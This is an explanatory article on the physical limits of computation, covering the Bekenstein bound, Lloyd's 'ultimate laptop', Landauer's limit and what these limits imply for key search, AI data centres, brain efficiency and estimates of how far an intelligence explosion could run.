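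*Bekenstein Bound for Approximately Local Charged States* (Hollands and Longo, 2025) extended the result to charged states and to only nearly confined states, with small correction terms. *Bekenstein's bound for wave packets* (Hollands, Longo and Morsella, 2026) proved a version for waves and showed that it can fail if the wave extends outside the region, unless one adds a term for the boundary. *Relative entropy for λφ⁴ in the Rindler wedge* (2026) obtained the bound for a field that interacts with itself.

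*Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (Borsten and Kim, 2026) pairs the memory bound with a limit on how much time a user can save through relativity. A user who accelerates away from a computer and meets it again has aged less than the machine, so the answer seems to arrive sooner. But acceleration also heats the user, and the temperature the user can survive limits the time saved. The argument that extra particle species cannot provide unlimited memory relies on an unproved conjecture about quantum gravity.

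The bound also limits communication. Light takes a time 2R/c to cross the system. *Area-Information Trade-Offs in Acceleration Radiation from Atoms Falling into Black Holes* (2026) shows that dividing the bound by this time gives a maximum rate of πE/(ħ ln 2) bits per second, which does not depend on the radius. For one kilogram, this is 3.9 × 10^51 bits per second, about 28 times Bremermann's limit.

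### The ultimate laptop

Lloyd combined the limits on speed and memory in an imagined one-kilogram, one-litre computer. This "ultimate laptop" computes with all its mass-energy, 8.99 × 10^16 joules, so it runs at 5.4258 × 10^50 operations per second, Lloyd's speed limit for one kilogram.

An exact figure for the computer's memory would require a complete theory of particles and gravity. Lloyd instead estimates the entropy the kilogram would have if all of it turned into light. Light at temperature T in a volume V has an energy of π²V(kT)⁴/(15ħ³c³). Setting this equal to the kilogram's 8.99 × 10^16 joules gives a temperature of 5.87 × 10^8 K. The entropy of light is 4E/(3T), which gives 2.04 × 10^8 joules per kelvin, or 2.13 × 10^31 bits. Including other particles would change little, since 10,000 times as many types would increase the memory only tenfold.

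Dividing speed by memory gives about 2.5 × 10^19 operations per bit per second, which Lloyd rounds to 10^19. A signal takes about 3 × 10^-10 seconds to cross the machine, and each bit can flip some 10^10 times while it travels. Distant parts must therefore work largely independently. (A caption in the paper gives the crossing time as 10^9 seconds, which is a slip.)

For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the Bekenstein bound is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits, or 75 billion times Lloyd's estimate. The gap is wide because the bound becomes tight only when a system's typical wavelength is about as large as the system. Light at 5.87 × 10^8 K has a typical wavelength of 2.5 × 10^-11 metres, billions of times smaller than the sphere. For ordinary objects the bound is correct but of little use, and the entropy of thermal radiation gives a much more realistic upper limit.

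### Errors and heat

The laptop computes reversibly, so it has to get rid of only the random bits left by error correction. Lloyd assumes that it sheds them as thermal radiation at the temperature of its memory. The surface of a one-litre cube can then emit about 7 × 10^40 bits per second, enough to cope with about one error in 10^10 operations. (The paper's rate per square metre is six times too high, but the paper multiplies it by the area of only one face of the cube, so the total is right.)

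Each of these bits carries away kT ln 2 of energy at 5.87 × 10^8 K. The total power is 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output, and the laptop would need to replace its mass-energy every 0.2 nanoseconds. At 300 K, Landauer's limit for the same bit rate is only 2 × 10^20 watts. But the rate at which a surface can radiate bits is proportional to the cube of its temperature, so a cool surface of this size could not radiate them fast enough. Lloyd concludes that the machine would have to run below its maximum speed.

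The problem is far worse without reversible computing. If every operation erased a bit at 300 K, the laptop would release at least 1.6 × 10^30 watts, about 4,000 times the Sun's output. Even at 5.87 × 10^8 K, its surface could radiate only about 1/4,000 of that. An irreversible computer of this size, even with unlimited power, could reach the speed limit only if it had a better way to remove heat than radiation.

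### Black holes and ordinary matter

Squeezing the laptop shortens the time its parts need to exchange signals, which helps with calculations that must proceed one step at a time. At the extreme, the laptop becomes a black hole with a radius of 1.485 × 10^-27 metres, about two trillionths of a proton's radius. It still performs 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, because its energy has not changed, but its memory falls to 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or about 4.8 petabytes. This exactly equals the Bekenstein bound for its mass and radius. A bit now takes longer to flip than a signal takes to travel around the horizon to the far side, so the machine is fully serial.

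Such a small black hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, after at most about 10^32 operations. The user would have to recover the answer from patterns in the escaping radiation, which is possible only if black holes return the information that falls into them. The evaporation would release as much energy as 21 million tons of TNT, and Lloyd told Johnson (2000) that building such a black hole "would be a dangerous thing to do".

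Lloyd's version in ordinary matter is much less extreme. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei, and each could store one bit. Electrical and magnetic forces between nuclei and electrons would allow about 10^15 operations per bit per second, or a total of 10^40 per second. The Margolus–Levitin theorem requires a computer this fast to hold only about 1.7 million joules of usable energy, roughly the amount in 40 grams of petrol. Heat is still a serious obstacle. If each operation erased a bit at 300 K, the computer would release at least 2.9 × 10^19 watts, more than 150 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Reading the memory would also be slow, since even 10^23 bits would take about 3,000 years at 10^12 bits per second.

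| One-kilogram computer | Memory (bits) | Operations per second | Operations per bit per second | Bekenstein bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one litre | 10^25 | 10^40 | 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^42 |
| Radiation, one litre | 2.1 × 10^31 | 5.4 × 10^50 | 2.5 × 10^19 | 1.6 × 10^42 |
| Black hole | 3.8 × 10^16 | 5.4 × 10^50 | 1.4 × 10^34 | 3.8 × 10^16 |

### Could anyone build it?

Lloyd gives no design for the radiation or black-hole versions and says there is no guarantee that anyone will ever reach the limits. His figures assume complete control over the machine's state, which he concedes "will be difficult to attain" and is impossible in practice today. A thermonuclear explosion releases some of the energy in matter, but nobody can control the explosion well enough to compute with it. Existing quantum computers work at low energies so that their operators can control them.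 Lloyd expects the memory limit to be easier to approach than the speed limit, because storing one bit per atom does not require releasing that energy. Physicists would need a theory of quantum gravity, which they do not yet have, to know whether anyone could program a black hole.

Lloyd's example of a "computation" under extreme conditions is a collision between two heavy nuclei in the accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The collision lasts about 10^-25 seconds, long enough for about 10^4 operations on 10^4 bits, or one operation per bit. The only way to program it is to choose the momenta and internal states of the nuclei before they collide.

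## Using the limits to cap computers and AI systems

The physical limits on computing restrict different resources, so any cap on what computers can do depends on which resource runs out first.

| Limit | What it bounds | Resource it counts | Value | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's limit | Heat per erased bit | Energy dissipated | kT ln 2, or 2.87 × 10^-21 J at 300 K | Reversible computing; colder hardware, less the cost of cooling |
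| Bremermann's limit | Bits processed per second | Mass | 1.36 × 10^50 per kilogram | A conjecture with a faulty derivation, so not binding |
| Margolus–Levitin theorem | Changes to a distinguishable state per second | Energy held | 4E/h, or 6.0 × 10^33 per joule | Computing through states that are not fully distinguishable, as in Jordan's design |
| Bekenstein bound | Bits stored | Energy held and radius | 2.9 × 10^26 for one joule within one metre | None known for ordinary memory, but more energy or room raises it |
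| Speed of light | Delay between parts | Distance | 3.3 nanoseconds per metre | Smaller machines, or work that the parts can do separately |

### Trying every key

A 256-bit encryption key has 2^256, or 1.16 × 10^77, possible values. At Bremermann's limit, a computer with the mass of the Earth would process 8.1 × 10^74 bits per second. If it could test each key in a single operation, it would try them all in 143 seconds, although a real test takes thousands of operations.

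The result is very different under Landauer's limit. If each test erases one bit at 300 K, the search releases at least 3.3 × 10^56 joules, as much as the Sun gives off in about 3 × 10^22 years. The Earth-mass computer would run out of energy long before finishing, because converting its entire mass to energy would power only 1.9 × 10^62 erasures, enough to test about 2^207 keys. Running it at 2.7 K, the temperature of deep space, would reduce the heat 110-fold, to what the Sun gives off in about 2.5 × 10^20 years.

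The two answers differ because the first leaves out heat and the second assumes that every key tested requires an erasure. A reversible computer could test a key, undo the test and step to the next key without erasing anything, but it would still have to correct errors. If one operation in 10^10 went wrong and each correction erased a single bit, the search would release as much heat as 2.8 × 10^12 years of the Sun's output, about 200 times the age of the universe. Thermodynamics therefore rules out an exhaustive search for a 256-bit key only if reversible computers cannot achieve far lower error rates.

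Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method from 1996, needs only about 2.7 × 10^38 tests. If each test erased one bit, together they would release 7.7 × 10^17 joules, which a one-gigawatt data centre uses in 24 years. The tests are reversible, so in principle they need no erasures, but *Bits per Joule* argues that preparing the qubits, measuring them and correcting their errors would still use energy on the scale of Landauer's limit. Time is a greater obstacle than heat. The tests must run one after another, and at a billion per second they would take 8.5 × 10^21 years. Splitting the keys among a million quantum computers would make the search only a thousand times faster, because each computer's search time is proportional to the square root of the number of keys it searches.

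### A real data centre

Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has 946 megawatts of power for its computing hardware and can perform 2.20 × 10^21 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) places it second among the sites Epoch AI tracks as of November 2026, behind New Carlisle at about 1,037 megawatts. According to the same source, about 80 per cent of such power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

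At 300 K, 946 megawatts could erase at most 3.3 × 10^29 bits per second under Landauer's limit. Colossus 2 uses 4.3 × 10^-13 joules for each 8-bit operation, enough to erase 150 million bits at that limit. The Margolus–Levitin speed limit hardly constrains Colossus 2, because even if each 8-bit operation takes 10,000 logical operations, the whole site needs to hold only about four billionths of a joule.

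*How far can we push computing?*, an article by Volkan Gurses, compares present technology with the physical limits. MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2026) introduced it with the remark that the laws of physics "leave plenty of room for improvement". According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), Gurses puts computing speed roughly 35 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from its limit and calls this gap the least bridgeable. He puts energy closest to its limit, less than six orders of magnitude away.

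The figure of 35 orders of magnitude is roughly the ratio of Lloyd's 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second to the 10^15 of a one-kilogram device. It therefore assumes a computer that can use all its mass-energy. The energy gap depends on what counts as one operation. Switching a single logic gate takes between 10^-16 and 10^-13 joules, which is 4.5 to 7.5 orders of magnitude more than Landauer's limit. An 8-bit operation at Colossus 2 takes about eight orders of magnitude more than the limit.

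Even a perfect chip could not reach Landauer's limit at full speed, because faster operation produces more heat. Potapov (2026), in *The Finite-Time Exergy Limit of Computation*, proposes a way to calculate the extra losses in hardware running at realistic speeds.

### How much room silicon has left

Conventional silicon chips will stop improving well before they reach Landauer's limit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the maximum energy efficiency of CMOS, the standard chip technology. They assumed that transistors will continue to lose their stored energy as heat whenever they switch, which excludes reversible designs.

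Ho and colleagues model the energy of each operation on 4-bit numbers as the energy to switch transistors plus the energy to charge the wires between them. Switching a transistor takes 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules, because the energy must be well above thermal noise for a bit to be reliable, and one operation needs 30 to 3,000 switches. The energy to charge a wire is proportional to its length and to the square of the voltage. Shorter wires and lower voltages would reduce it, but they consider anything below about 0.1 volts unrealistic, compared with about 0.7 volts today, because the "on" and "off" currents become too similar and correcting the resulting errors would cancel the energy savings.

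They sampled many combinations of these values, and their central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, uncertain by about a factor of five either way. This is about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023. The H100 figure is for 16-bit numbers, so the comparison assumes that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits. Under the same assumption, Colossus 2 as a whole is about 500 times less efficient than the ceiling, although some of its power goes to equipment other than processors.

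Chipmakers may be slow to approach these limits. *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) presents data through 2025 showing that Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip has historically doubled about every two years, is slowing. Koomey still expects gains from smaller switches and better software, but says they will require changes in technology, organisation and business models.

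Energy was also a small part of the cost of computing when Ho and colleagues wrote. An H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If hardware becomes much cheaper while electricity does not, energy efficiency will limit how much computation a fixed budget can buy.

### How much room there is above the brain

Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), inferred from the physical limits that machines could far exceed the human brain. The size of the gap depends on how much computation the brain does, which nobody knows.

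Joseph Carlsmith investigated this in 2020 for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. One of his approaches, the "limit method", uses Landauer's limit, which implies that a brain running on 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most 6.7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each floating-point operation (a step of arithmetic such as a multiplication) corresponds to at least one erasure in the brain, a computer needs no more than about 7 × 10^21 such operations per second to match the brain. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020) records Carlsmith's discussion with Kaplan, a physicist, about applying the limit to the brain.

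This is only an upper bound, and probably a very loose one. In *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second are enough. Colossus 2 performs about two million times as many, though at low precision.

If the estimate of 10^15 is right and each operation needs about ten erasures, a 20-watt computer at Landauer's limit could do nearly a million times as much as the brain. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky likewise claimed in 2021 that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit.

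Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* disputes this and puts the brain within about one order of magnitude of the limit for its size. Cannell argues that noise would make a bit useless at Landauer's limit, about 0.02 electronvolts, and that a reliable bit needs about 1 electronvolt. Cannell then treats a wire as a chain of segments about a nanometre long, each of which must use this much energy to pass on a bit. By this estimate, the brain's wiring needs about 1 watt. The synapses, the connections between neurons, need another 0.1 to 1 watt if they work like 8-bit analogue multipliers. Cannell puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts, about 5 to 9 times the total.

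On this view, an AI that matched the brain would already have used up most of the possible gains in conventional hardware, so it could not quickly pull far ahead by designing better chips.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* rejects each step. A computer can in principle recover most of the energy that makes a bit reliable. Multiplication does not have to be analogue, and the minimum energy for a digital 8-bit multiplication is below 0.32 electronvolts, compared with Cannell's 6,000. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

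The wire model also conflicts with measurements. Cannell's lower bound is about 10 femtojoules (10^-14 joules) per bit per millimetre. One winner of a prize contest on Cannell's claims calculated that a commercial 100-metre coaxial cable could carry 160 billion bits per second while losing about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Steven Byrnes, another winner, explained that the voltage along a short wire rises almost everywhere at once, so the wire does not copy the bit from segment to segment. The organiser had been sympathetic to Cannell but ended up "much more skeptical", according to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*.

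Cannell replied that the claim applied only to conventional, irreversible computers, and agreed to say so more carefully. That narrower claim is an engineering forecast, which a new kind of hardware could prove wrong.

Energy efficiency may also matter less than the debate suggests. One reader's comment on *Brain Efficiency* compares brains with birds, which fly further per calorie than aircraft but cannot match their speed. Cannell estimates that with the right software, a thousand GPUs, the chips that run most AI, could run a thousand brain-sized agents at about 1 kilowatt each, 100 times the brain's power. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, each agent's electricity would cost less than $900 a year.

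Other writers cite the physics without deriving a ceiling from it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, lists the minimum energy for erasing a bit among the constraints on powerful AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Sequoia Capital's *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion* makes the general point that any superintelligence is subject to the physical limits of computation. In a passage quoted in *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025), the researcher complains that people who discuss superintelligence as an abstract idea forget that "computation is physical". These points are true, but they rule out little while hardware remains millions of times less efficient than Landauer's limit allows.

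### How far an intelligence explosion could run

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) try to estimate a ceiling on the growth of "effective compute" during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development. Effective compute is computation adjusted for software efficiency, so software that needs half as many operations doubles it.

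| Source of growth | Room left, in orders of magnitude | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 13 | Comparison with human learning |
| Chip technology | About 2 in silicon, or 6 in total near Landauer's limit | Operations per joule |
| Chip production | About 5 on Earth, and 9 more in space | Available solar energy |

The total is about 24 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth, or 33 with all the Sun's output. Davidson and colleagues call the work a rough research note and say they have limited confidence in it.

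Only the chip estimate uses Landauer's limit. Davidson and colleagues assume ten erasures for each 8-bit operation, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule at 300 K, compared with about 10^13 for chips at the time. Ten erasures is optimistic for an ordinary irreversible circuit, which discards many intermediate results.

More than half of the Earth-based total comes from software, and this part is not derived from any physical law. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 operations and assume that training a future model, GPT-6, will take 10^29, which is five orders of magnitude more. They add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude because the brain is probably far from the best possible learner. This gives a range of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

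The assumed training run now looks too large to represent the field. Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Starting from 10^26, the same method gives a range of 6 to 14.

### From operations to capability

To tell whether a limit on operations rules out a task, one must know how many operations the task needs. Bremermann and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby used Bremermann's limit to argue that brute force cannot solve large problems. An Earth-mass computer running at that limit for ten billion years would process fewer than 10^93 bits. It could not try every combination of 309 yes-or-no variables, because there are about 10^93 of them.

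But a better method may not need to try them all. In one puzzle, 324 lamps are arranged in a square grid, pressing a lamp switches it and its neighbours, and the aim is to turn every lamp off. There are 3 × 10^97 combinations of presses, too many for the Earth-mass computer to try. Solving the puzzle as 324 linear equations takes roughly 34 million elementary steps, which a phone can do in less than a second.

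Kaplan wrote in the same 2026 article that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and others, estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, three years of better algorithms would match the entire 200-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues expect from silicon. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so hardware still matters to algorithmic progress.

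For any fixed task, such gains must eventually end. If the number of operations needed for a training run started at 10^26 and fell sixfold every year, the run would need less than one operation after 34 years. Some tasks also have a proven minimum number of operations. Any method that sorts a million items by comparing them in pairs needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Grover's algorithm is essentially the best possible for searching an unstructured list. For tasks like these, a limit on operations per second sets a minimum time.

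No such proof exists for most of what people want from AI, partly because an imperfect answer is often good enough. Chess has about 5 × 10^44 possible positions. Even at Landauer's limit, Colossus 2 would need nearly 50 million years to erase one bit for each of them. Yet chess programs on ordinary computers beat the best human players after examining only a tiny fraction of those positions.
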